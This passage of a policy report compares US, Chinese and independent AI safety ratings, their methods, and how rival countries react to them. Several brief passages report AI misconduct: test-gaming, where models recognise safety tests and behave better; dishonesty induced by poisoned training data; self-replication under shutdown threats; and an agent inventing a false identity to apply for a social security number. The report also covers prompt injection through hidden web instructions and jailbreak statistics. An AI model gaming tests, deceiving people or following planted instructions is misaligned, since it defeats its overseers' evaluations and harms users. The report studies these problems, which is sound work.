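Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark observed in his newsletter, Import AI, that the study's choice of risks and its findings resembled those of Western laboratories. The study is not fully independent of Concordia's work, however. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the laboratory wrote the underlying framework with Concordia.

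*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated the study with tests of 13 models, eight Chinese and five American. The American models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. The update covered five of the original seven areas and left out biological and chemical weapons, which are among the dangers that most worry American testers.

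Liu and colleagues used hacking puzzles and 32 simulated environments to test whether models could carry out cyberattacks. The models quickly solved easy and medium puzzles, but they failed those that required long planning and seldom recovered from a mistake. In the deception experiments, training a model on data with only 1–5% bad examples was enough to make it dishonest in unrelated areas. The self-replication tests now included a scenario in which a model faced repeated threats of termination.

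These results are old by the standards of December 2026. All 13 models were available by the end of January, before the current generation, and the limit that Liu and colleagues found in hacking ability no longer held by July, when Kimi K3 completed its simulated network attack.

### What official testers mean by safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and official tests use it broadly. According to Concordia AI, CAICT found in its November 2025 report on AI safety that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese ones focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

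CAICT's tests have found safety problems in Chinese developers' models. In July 2025 it graded 15 open-source coding models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Z.ai. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. Non-experts got working attack code from the models in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of advanced attacks on their safeguards.

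These are unflattering results from a state body, but they are hard to use because, as ChinAI points out, CAICT anonymises most of what it reports. A buyer may learn that some Chinese model did badly but not which one. For its 2026 round, CAICT planned to test models in June and July, issue certificates and publicise the results.

CAICT's published grades add to the imbalance in CAISI's work because they too are about Chinese models. This is because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so a Chinese tester has little reason to certify their models.

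The industry ministry's new benchmark focuses more on content. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the ministry's research centre was recruiting companies and experts to help build it. The benchmark's six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It covers 31 risks in five categories and will combine automated stress tests with human review.

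TC260's 2024 security requirements for generative AI services also list 31 risks in five categories, the first of which is content that violates "core socialist values". If the ministry is reusing that list, as seems likely, a model's political answers will count towards its safety score.

TC260 also writes the national AI Safety Governance Framework, which names risks and countermeasures but doesn't grade models. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) reports that the government drafted version 2.0 with research organisations and leading companies and released it in September 2025. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026, shortly before President Xi met President Trump. The same month, Concordia's newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks.

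The framework affects ratings indirectly, through standards that testers can measure models against. After the first version in 2024, TC260 published a plan of the standards needed to put the framework into practice. A new risk in the framework may therefore take years to appear in test results. CAICT's benchmark shows a similar lag. Version 2.0, from February 2026, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, but the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list.

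The table compares the official tests on both sides.

| Subject | CAISI's assessments of Chinese models | Official Chinese tests |
|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks | Tested | Tested by CAICT on coding models |
| Jailbreaks | Tested | Tested by CAICT and planned for the ministry's benchmark |
| Dangerous biology | Tested on GLM-5.2 | Misuse in dangerous fields added to CAICT's benchmark in 2026 |
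| Deception and loss of control | Not tested | Added to CAICT's benchmark in 2026 |
| Privacy, fairness, false statements | Not tested | Planned for the ministry's benchmark |
| Political content | Agreement with party narratives counts against a model | Breaking domestic rules on content and values counts against a model |

A developer could satisfy both governments on most of these. Refusing to write malware and ignoring malicious instructions hidden in an email make a model safer by either standard. Concordia and the Shanghai laboratory have published more on loss of control than either government's testing office. CAICT's 2025 report gave that danger a medium-to-low priority because the harm, though very severe, seemed unlikely soon.

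Political content is different, because a change that improves a model's result on one side's test can make it fail the other's. An accurate answer about the Tiananmen massacre would count in a model's favor with CAISI but could lower its content safety score in China. Both sides have faulted DeepSeek's R1. CAISI criticized it for repeating party narratives, while CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group found that 6% of its written reasoning fell into "sensitive categories" and called this a new kind of content risk.

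China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the Chinese state's view of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". This gives a foreign government a strong reason to ignore a Chinese score for value alignment, but not to ignore CAICT's malware results, which measure something both countries want to prevent. Foreign users need a separate score for each subject, because a single overall grade would not let them accept one result and reject the other.

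### Official warnings about foreign AI

In early 2026, three Chinese government bodies issued warnings about OpenClaw, a popular open-source program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger that lets AI models act on a user's computer. In February, the industry ministry's vulnerability database listed certain versions as relatively high risk. In March, the national cybersecurity response team warned that attackers could make the program leak data by hiding instructions in web pages. The Ministry of State Security then published a guide to using OpenClaw safely, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which also warned that the program could spread misinformation.

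OpenClaw is neither American nor a model, and it can run on models from either country. The warnings are still a useful example of how Chinese authorities treat risky foreign software, and they hold up reasonably well by the standards applied to CAISI. The danger was real, since researchers from CAICT and two Chinese universities disclosed a flaw in OpenClaw and supplied a fix. Hidden instructions are also the kind of attack that CAISI used against DeepSeek's agents. The authorities published advice for users, companies and cloud providers rather than simply telling people to buy Chinese products, and an industry alliance began testing the Chinese cloud services that hosted the program.

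The warnings are weaker than CAISI's reports as measurement. They list possible attacks so that users know what to guard against, but they don't show how often the attacks succeed or whether a Chinese alternative would resist them better. CAISI's figures for DeepSeek let readers compare failure rates.

Relations over American models have been more hostile. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* described "tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models" in the run-up to the July 2026 conference. A restriction on a model can be justified, but it is not a rating, and outsiders can't judge it without the test results behind it.

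In September China's foreign ministry dismissed an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "fearmongering" (Linford, 2026, *Beijing calls the AI slowdown a Cold War playbook*). Amodei had called for slower AI development and urged Washington to hold China back. The ministry's reply gave as little information about the safety of Claude as Lutnick's remarks on "adversary AI" gave about DeepSeek's, though Lutnick's remarks came with tests that readers could examine.

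## Do raters in different countries reach the same results, and why do they differ?

Raters in different countries mostly agree on how well models resist jailbreaks and how good they are at cyberattacks. They disagree about political content, about how much a company's published safety plans should count, and therefore about which developers are safest overall. Some of that disagreement is political, but differences in method can also produce large gaps. In 2024, for example, three friendly governments gave the same model the same reading test and got scores up to nine points apart.

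### The AI Safety Index

A few prominent raters are independent of both the US and Chinese governments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute is an American non-profit that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI. Much of its money came from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Elon Musk funded its first research grants in 2015, but its reviewers still gave his company xAI an F.

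Seven outside experts set the grades. Three work in the United States, two in Canada, one in Britain and one in China. The reviewer in China, Yi Zeng, is a professor at Renmin University and heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The table shows the overall grades, with scores out of 4.3, and the grades in five of the six areas.

| Developer | Home | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Governance | Information sharing |
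|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | C− | B− |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | D− | D |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | D |
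| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | D− |

In the sixth area, which covers plans for controlling AI more capable than humans, nobody got more than a D+.

Nationality explains only part of these results. The five American-owned developers average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, but the gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is nearly twice the gap between those averages. The only European company came last.

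The Chinese developers got their best grades on current harms, the area that relies most on tests of the models. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C−, ahead of Meta and xAI. The Chinese developers did much worse in areas where reviewers graded published plans, policies and test reports. None of the three had published a full safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than leadership of their own.

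The institute admits that relying on public information makes it hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. It also surveyed developers to fill gaps in the public record. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, and they took the top five places. Answering may have raised their grades, or companies with good answers may have been more willing to respond.

The Future of Life Institute tried to be fair to Chinese companies by using the same search procedures for every company, grading against absolute standards and giving reviewers background on Chinese law. But some indicators suit Western companies better. One covers reports to a G7 process, although China is not in the G7, and another covers the European Union's code of practice. Two more reward companies for co-operating with the institute, one by completing its survey and the other by endorsing a 2025 statement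 against superintelligence that it organised.

Each reviewer's grades are confidential. If the institute published them, outsiders could look for home bias by comparing how Zeng and the other reviewers graded the same companies, much as Fuchs and Gehring did with credit ratings. The test would be weak, though better than none, because only one reviewer is in China.

A grade based on disclosure can also become outdated as soon as a company publishes a new policy. The reviewers used evidence only up to June 3. Around the start of December, DeepSeek published a policy for managing systemic risks, including stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. That policy could raise DeepSeek's next grade before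 the company changes any of its models.

### How many safety tests do Chinese developers publish?

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a Californian firm that sells research on chips and AI, checked 857 models for published safety results. Nine leading Chinese companies released these models between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 models had a published result that researchers could match to the specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

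This is good evidence of what a foreign buyer can read, but not of how much testing the companies do. They may test privately, and Chinese rules require providers of public chatbots to assess their safety before registering them with the authorities. The percentage also depends on how the firm counted. Including the early years lowers it, because few developers anywhere published safety tests in 2021. A company that releases one model in six sizes might add six to the total.

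The count leaves out American companies, so it can't show that Chinese developers publish less than American ones. The AI Safety Index is better evidence that they do. Its reviewers gave the three leading American-owned developers at least a B− for information sharing and no Chinese developer more than a D, though xAI, an American company, also got a D.

### How pro-China are Chinese models?

In October 2026, Vals AI, an American company that tests AI models, returned to CAISI's question about political narratives. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, its researcher Ozerov (2026) asked models from six countries hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, described the government favourably "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or sided with government authority on a question of values. Scores ran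 from −1 to +1.

The six most pro-China models were all Chinese, led by DeepSeek's R1, and the five least pro-China were all American. In between, models from different countries were mixed, with Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro leaning towards China less than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash said yes and cited the United Nations and journalists. Recent Chinese models other than DeepSeek's rarely refused to answer, so a test that counted only refusals would miss most of the pro-China lean.

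Ozerov also found that the result depended heavily on how testers asked:

- Most models, American ones included, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English. The difference was much larger for Chinese models.
- Telling a model that a company in the United States was using it generally reduced its lean towards China.
- Forcing a yes-or-no answer sometimes changed the results substantially. Models were also more likely to recognise that they were being tested and to reason about which answer the tester expected.
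- Running Chinese models inside software for coding agents typically reduced both their refusals and their support for official positions.

A rater in Washington who asks questions in English could therefore honestly report a smaller lean than a rater in Taipei who asks in Chinese. CAISI saw the same difference between English and Chinese with Kimi K2 Thinking.

The study is more useful than CAISI's original headline because it covers more countries and shows how the score changes. But its questions, like those in CAISI's test, are only about China. Its definition of a favourable answer is also openly Western, so a Chinese official could accept every measurement and draw the opposite conclusion.

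### Where the verdicts agree

The table compares ratings of the same model, developer or group of models by raters in different countries. In some comparisons, the raters tested different versions or ran their tests months apart.

| Subject | First rater | Second rater | Same verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak resistance in 2025 | CAISI (US): DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed 94% of malicious requests, American reference models 8% | Concordia AI (China): only GPT and Claude models consistently scored above 80 out of 100 | Yes |
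| GLM-5.2, cyber capability | CAISI (US): level with Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI: level with Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks | Yes |
| GLM-5.3, cyber capability | CAISI (US): strongest open-weight model | Japan's AI Safety Institute: more than twice its predecessor's score at writing attack code | Compatible |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, capability | CAISI (US): eight months behind the American frontier | Concordia AI (China): dangerous capabilities below those of the best models | Yes |
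| xAI | Future of Life Institute (US): F | Concordia AI (China): Grok's loss-of-control risk rose sharply | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1, political content | CAISI and Vals AI (US): repeats official Chinese positions | CAICT and Ant Group (China): 6% of its written reasoning was sensitive | Both critical, for opposite reasons |
| DeepSeek, overall | Future of Life Institute (US): F, eighth of nine | Concordia AI (China): V4 Pro with guardrails at least as safe as comparable open-weight models | No |

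The first row is the most persuasive, because CAISI and Concordia used different tests and Concordia's result was unfavorable to its own country's developers. The agreement about GLM-5.2 is a weaker test of national bias, because Britain and the United States are allies.

The two overall verdicts on DeepSeek don't contradict each other. The Index's reviewers graded the company, largely on what it had published by June. Concordia tested one model in November, after DeepSeek hired it to. A buyer choosing a model would care more about Concordia's results, while a government worried about what DeepSeek might build next would find the Index's grade more useful.

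Raters also disagree about what a safety rating should cover. The Index's reviewers criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", a subject that appears in neither CAISI's assessments nor the official Chinese tests. The topics a single rater covers can also change. CAICT's first AI safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered models' desire for power and hostility to humanity, but its update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucinations, or made-up statements, according to ChinAI. Many comparisons between raters are impossible simply because one side didn't run the test that year.

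### One model, three governments

The International Network of government testing institutes has run three joint exercises to study testing methods. Its members had no dispute with one another and were not competing, so differences between their results are good evidence of how much the choice of method affects a result.

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, in late 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the model's scores on GSM8K, a set of primary school mathematics problems. Singapore measured 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, even though Singapore and the United States had shown the model the same worked examples.

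The three teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how each program picked the final answer out of the model's text and to how much text it let the model write. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

Rivals who kept their code and logs private could not have found this mistake. A 6.5-point gap would have looked like bias, and each side could have cited a published number as evidence.

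The second test, SQuAD2.0, had no mistake. It measures reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer. The scores below are higher when a model gives more of the right answer and adds less that is wrong.

| Institute | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic, no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic, four examples | 77.5 |
| US | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

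The gap between the American and British scores is about 19 times their combined margin of error, so it isn't due to chance. The American team spent extra time finding instructions that helped the model do well. The American score is a better guide to what the model can do, and the British score is probably closer to what a user with a simple prompt would get.

This choice matters for cross-border ratings because a rater usually knows some models better than others. An American tester who has spent years writing prompts for Claude may unintentionally get better results from it than from GLM. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the Network's first guidance under its new name, says testers should always score different models' answers the same way, but it allows prompts to vary when the aim is to find each model's best performance. Testers should record every change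 so that others can judge whether the comparison was fair.

### When the settings don't matter, and when they do

The third exercise suggests that many choices of method make little difference. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how British, Australian and European Union testers gave two open-weight models, labelled Model E and Model F, ten attempts at each of a set of hacking puzzles. The testers then changed one setting at a time.

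Rewording the agents' instructions had no significant effect on their success. Neither did removing one of their tools, because they found ways to work without it. Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) produced almost no extra successes, and both models had stopped improving before they reached 1 million.

The choice of puzzles mattered far more. Model E solved about 68% of the puzzles in one set, Intercode, and 11% of those in a harder set, Cybench. One rater could therefore call the model a capable hacker and another could call it nearly useless, both citing correct figures.

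The finding about token budgets may not hold for newer systems. Seah and colleagues warn that a low limit could understate what more capable models can do. The models in their exercise were weak enough that they stopped making progress before they used up their tokens, but a model that can keep making progress for hours would gain more from a larger budget.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected the two models differently. When testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's changed much less. In a comparison of prompts at a temperature of 1.0, E solved 68% of the Intercode tasks and F solved 57%. A 39% fall from that level would lower E's score to about 41%, well below F's. Two raters whose tests differed only in temperature could therefore rank the models in opposite orders.

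Faulty test environments can do the same. A keyword search found signs of technical trouble, such as missing files or failed connections, in 13% of Model E's failed attempts on Intercode and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one puzzle referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" that was actually named "encrypt.py", which directly caused four failures in ten attempts. Stronger models might have worked around these faults, so the faults probably lowered weaker models' scores most and exaggerated the gap between the two.

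### Who marks the answers?

Safety tests often involve judging whether an answer would help someone do harm, and raters increasingly leave that judgment to another AI model because human reviewers are slow and expensive.

The Network's second exercise tested this practice in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports how two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, responded to jailbreak attempts and to prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. An AI judge and human speakers of each language marked the answers. A separate part of the exercise used more than 130,000 prompts about cybersecurity, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

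The AI judge disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The human markers rated 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The judge's disagreement rate in Japanese was therefore larger than the average difference between the two models, which was 11.4 percentage points.

Disagreements usually arose over answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of another person's hair. The model mentioned legal concerns but also explained what the DNA test would need. The AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human marker rejected it.

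Agents were harder to mark. In the third exercise, two AI judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both were stricter. So even if a Chinese and an American rater used the same AI judge, it could mark agents too strictly in Mandarin and too leniently in English.

Human raters also apply their own country's law. Canadian testers had to judge a Cantonese prompt that treated copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* as a breach of copyright. The request was harmless in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired in 2016. In Britain, copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death, so the poem is protected until 2036 and a model that helps copy it should fail there, even though it should pass in Canada.

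Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English, and jailbreak protection was the weakest of the five areas. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of the answers to jailbreak attempts were acceptable for at least one of the two models. But on privacy, English scored eight points below the best other language for one model and about 14 below for the other. A rater who tests only in English can miss faults that matter to users elsewhere, or find faults that those users would not encounter.

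In its guidance, the Network advises testers to check an automated marker against human judgments on a representative sample. But the guidance excludes adversarial tests of safeguards, tests of agents, and tests of how models tend to behave. It therefore offers the least help with the jailbreak and loss-of-control tests that safety raters publish most often.

### Questions the models have already seen

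Scale AI, an American data company, wrote new problems that matched GSM8K in style and difficulty to see how much models gain from having trained on public questions. *中国AI被美国榜单坑惨了！换张中国考卷，千问、Kimi排名当场反转* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), reports that some models did markedly worse on the new problems, by up to about eight percentage points. A rater using the old questions and a rater using the new ones would publish different scores for the same model, and the rater with the lower score would look hostile.

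UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Canadian institute's proposed compromise between public and private tests. Testers would be as open as possible about their aims and methods, and withhold only sensitive details such as weapons material, cyber datasets and working jailbreaks. This would expose differences like the one over SQuAD2.0, where the institutes had used different prompts, but it would not reveal a badly worded private question.

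### Models that know they are being tested

A model may behave better when it recognises a safety test. In June 2026 the Singapore laboratory Neo Research reported that Chinese models had begun to do this much more often. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes how the laboratory's founders placed models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in fictional scenarios that threatened the models' goals or continued operation. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

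Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored close to 80% on the same measure. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Neo Research is one of the few independent laboratories that run such tests on Chinese models, so other raters have had little chance to confirm the result.

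Two honest raters can get different results if a model suspects a test more often in one rater's scenario than in the other's. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model misbehaves in 2% of runs when it suspects a test and 20% when it does not. It suspects a test 80% of the time in the first rater's crude scenario, but only 20% of the time in the second rater's realistic one.

- First rater: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%
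- Second rater: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.4%

The second rater would report nearly three times as much misbehaviour for the same model. Models' ability to recognise tests can also distort comparisons between countries. If American models noticed tests more often than Chinese ones in early 2026, and behaved better when they noticed, the same test would have made American models look safer relative to Chinese ones than they really were.

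Nobody has shown how large this effect is in published ratings. A model that recognises a test also doesn't always behave well. In the Network's third exercise, an agent that seemed to think it was in a simulation advised people to use such simulations responsibly, but it also invented a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number. Raters can at least report how often a model mentioned being tested, as Concordia did for V4 Pro's shutdown test.

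### How weights reverse a ranking

In this invented example, two raters have the same results for two models but weight them differently.

| | Jailbreak resistance | Locally required content rules | Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 40 | 85 | 65 |
| Model B | 70 | 80 | 71 | 75 |

The first rater cares mostly about jailbreaks, so it gives model A a score of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85, which puts A well ahead of B. The second rater weights the two subjects equally and puts B first. The order switches when the weight on jailbreak resistance crosses two-thirds of the total. Both raters measured correctly, so more testing would not settle their disagreement.

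In the AI Safety Index, the order of Meta and Z.ai depends on how the areas are weighted. The six areas count equally towards the overall score, which puts Meta well ahead. If each letter grade has its usual numerical value, Z.ai would overtake Meta once current harms counted for about 45% of the total instead of a sixth. Reviewers could also weigh the indicators within each area as they liked, so readers can't separate the evidence behind a published grade from the reviewers' judgments about what matters.

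In December 2026, an American and a Chinese rater ranked the same two models in opposite order, although both were measuring capability rather than safety. 网易 reported that Alibaba's Qwen4 Max beat Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro by 61.66% to 60.88% on the Vals Index, which comes from the same American company that studied pro-China lean. The next day, a new edition of the Chinese Knowledge Work Intelligence Index put Kimi ahead by 49.93 to 44.58.

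The Vals Index weights its subjects by their share of the American economy. Finance counts for 52.3%, coding for 36.6%, law for 7.8% and tax for 3.3%. A 1.5-point lead in finance would therefore explain Qwen's overall lead even if the two models tied on everything else. One finance question is about the accounts of Centene, an American health insurer, and depends on American insurance rules. The Chinese index tests whether models can follow Chinese regulations and business practices.

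The NetEase article concludes that American standards have long misjudged Chinese AI. The reversal is poor evidence for that, because both models are Chinese and neither rater had a national reason to prefer either. The two indexes also use different questions and weights, so the scores don't show which difference changed the order. The organisation behind the Chinese index runs a network of experts who design, label and evaluate AI tasks, so it has a commercial interest in persuading companies that foreign tests are inadequate.

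The article's argument about buyers is stronger. An accurate ranking built for the American economy can still lead a factory in Suzhou to the wrong model. The factory can't easily use GPT or Claude, and it has little need for a model that understands American health insurance. Manufacturing makes up 26.6% of China's economy and 10.5% of America's, but the Vals Index doesn't cover it separately.

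## How do governments, publics and buyers respond to a rating from a rival country?

Governments and publics tend to discount criticism from a rival country, often with good reason. The evidence comes mainly from research on human rights, because no published experiment appears to have tested whether people trust an AI evaluation less when it comes from a rival. Many American firms use Chinese models despite official warnings, but this doesn't necessarily mean they disbelieve the warnings, since a firm can believe a warning and still prefer the cheaper model.

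### When disbelief is rational

Suppose a ministry in Jakarta thinks a foreign model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a rater then either flags the model or clears it. A fair rater flags 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A partisan rater, who wants the model to look bad, flags 95% of unsafe models and 70% of safe ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives these results:

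| Rater | Chance the model is unsafe after a flag | Chance the model is safe after a clean verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.10) = 90% | 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.10) = 90% |
| Partisan | 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70) = 58% | 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05) = 86% |

The partisan rater's flag barely changes the ministry's initial estimate of 50%, because this rater flags most models. Its clean verdict is almost as informative as a fair rater's, because it clears few models and nearly all of those are safe. Findings against a rater's interest are therefore the most informative. Someone who suspects CAISI of partisanship should give more weight to its report that 31 known hijacking attacks all failed against GLM-5.2 than to its criticism of DeepSeek.

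The ministry will rarely know whether a rater is partisan, so readers can reason soundly and still disagree about a flagged model. A reader in Washington who thinks there is a 10% chance that the rater is partisan should put the chance that the model is unsafe at 85%, while a reader in Beijing who thinks there is a 90% chance that the rater is partisan should put it at 60%.

A flag should also make readers more suspicious of the rater, since partisan raters flag more often. A reader who thought the rater was equally likely to be fair or partisan should think it 62% likely to be partisan after a flag. A rater that publishes only criticism can lose credibility this way even if all the criticism is accurate.

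Agreement between raters with opposite biases is much more persuasive. A Chinese rater who protects Chinese models might flag only 30% of unsafe ones and 5% of safe ones. If this rater and the partisan American one both flagged a model, the chance that it is unsafe would rise to 89%, provided their mistakes are independent. That is almost as good as a fair rater's flag. This is why Concordia AI's jailbreak results strengthened CAISI's verdict on DeepSeek so much.

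The underlying theory comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. A sender who knows something advises a receiver who has to act. The receiver can't check the advice, and the sender faces no direct penalty for false advice. In the paper's best-known example, applied here to danger, the true danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the sender wants the receiver to act as if it were higher by an amount b. The sender can then credibly give broad grades at most, because the receiver would subtract the exaggeration from any precise figure and the sender would exaggerate more to make up for it.

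If b is 0.05, the sender can convey at most three grades. "Low" covers dangers from 0 to 0.13, "medium" from 0.13 to 0.47, and "high" anything above 0.47. "Low" is therefore much more precise than "high", which covers more than half the scale. With a larger b there are fewer grades, and once b reaches 0.25 the receiver learns nothing.

This theory fits Lutnick's remarks about "adversary AI" better than it fits CAISI's public tests, because a false result from those tests could embarrass CAISI. Its private tests fall in between, because other raters can at least measure something similar.

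### Governments listen more to their friends

Since 2008, governments have reviewed each other's human rights records at the United Nations through the Universal Periodic Review. The government under review must say publicly which recommendations it accepts. In *The relational politics of shame*, Terman and Voeten (2017) analysed 41,066 of these recommendations and scored their severity from 1 (praise or a request for minimal change) to 3 (a demand to change behaviour). They measured political closeness by how similarly two countries voted at the UN, and also looked at alliances, arms sales and aid.

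A reviewing government that was one standard deviation closer politically to the country under review was 0.13 points less severe on average. Even after accounting for the subject and severity of the recommendation and for stable differences between countries, the country under review was six percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation from that government, and eight points more likely if the recommendation was among the harshest.

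The content of a recommendation still mattered more than its source. A demand to change behaviour was 28 percentage points less likely to be accepted than praise or a minimal request. Friendly countries may also choose demands that are easier to meet, in ways that a three-point scale can't measure.

Terman and Voeten suggest that a friend's criticism is harder to dismiss as a cynical attack, and that rejecting it could damage a useful relationship. Only the first reason would make a friend's rating more believable. Some evidence supports the second, since governments were five or six points more likely to accept recommendations from countries that supplied them with weapons, but a government may accept its arms supplier's recommendation without thinking it is right.

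By analogy, Beijing would probably be more receptive to a critical rating of DeepSeek from Malaysia, which often votes with China at the United Nations, than to the same rating from Washington. But Malaysia would also have more reason to soften the rating or not publish it. UChicago News' *Why shaming other countries often backfires* describes this as the central dilemma of Terman's later book: countries shame each other most when it is least likely to work.

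### Why American criticism can backfire in China

*Citizens and Condemnation* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2018) reports a February 2016 experiment on how 1,200 Chinese internet users reacted to foreign criticism. One group read that an American spokeswoman had criticised women's rights in China and said the government must improve them. Another read the same words from an African Union spokeswoman, and a control group read nothing.

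The American criticism made people more satisfied with women's rights in China. Their sense of grievance fell by about 6.6 percentage points compared with the control group, and their willingness to sign a petition for improvements fell by about 7.7 points. The African Union's criticism had no effect on grievances. The backlash was stronger among people with more national pride, which fits the idea that they were defending their country.

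Both groups that had read criticism later saw an extra sentence in which the spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government rather than the Chinese people. After that, the backlash against the American criticism vanished. This evidence is weaker than the main result because Gruffydd-Jones showed the sentence to everyone in both groups, and some of the backlash might have faded by the end of the survey without it.

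A similar pattern appeared outside the survey. In the five days after President Obama met the Dalai Lama in 2011, Chinese people with above-average patriotism became over 11 percentage points more likely to call China democratic.

These results may not carry over to AI. Few people feel as strongly about a chatbot's resistance to jailbreaks as about women's rights, and the respondents were richer and more urban than the Chinese population as a whole. If they do carry over, the wording of a rating matters a great deal. A cabinet secretary's comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" gives Chinese readers a reason to defend their country, but a report that one company's model leaks login codes might not.

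Chinese state media also control which foreign criticism the public hears. Gruffydd-Jones counted at least 228 instances of foreign human rights pressure in the *People's Daily* between 1979 and 2011. In the four weeks after a diplomatic or military incident with the United States, the paper reported about five times as much American criticism as at other times. It reported less of this criticism after official Chinese visits to the United States. It seldom covered criticism from neutral non-Western sources, which Chinese readers are more inclined to believe than American criticism.

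News of the critic's own failings can lead people to question their own country's record. *Call Me By Your Name* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2025) found that stories about American racial discrimination helped the Chinese government's image, but also made Chinese respondents more supportive of minority rights and more critical of China's own record. A CAISI report on a dangerous American model might likewise give Beijing a propaganda victory while making Chinese readers more concerned about AI safety at home.

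A country that rejects a bad rating from a rival may not win over the rival's public. *Does defiance work* reports experiments in which Americans read that Japan or China had rejected foreign criticism of its human rights record. The rejection raised Americans' support for Japan, an ally, but not for China. It also weakened their support for the local people claiming those rights, so a flat denial may reduce outside pressure even if it doesn't win over the foreign public.

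People in third countries can be more open to a source that has a stake in the matter. *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025) describes a randomised experiment in which people in 19 countries saw real messages from the Chinese and American governments. The Chinese messages persuaded people that China's political model was superior. Neither government can therefore assume that undecided countries will discount its rival's account of AI safety.

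### When international rankings change policy

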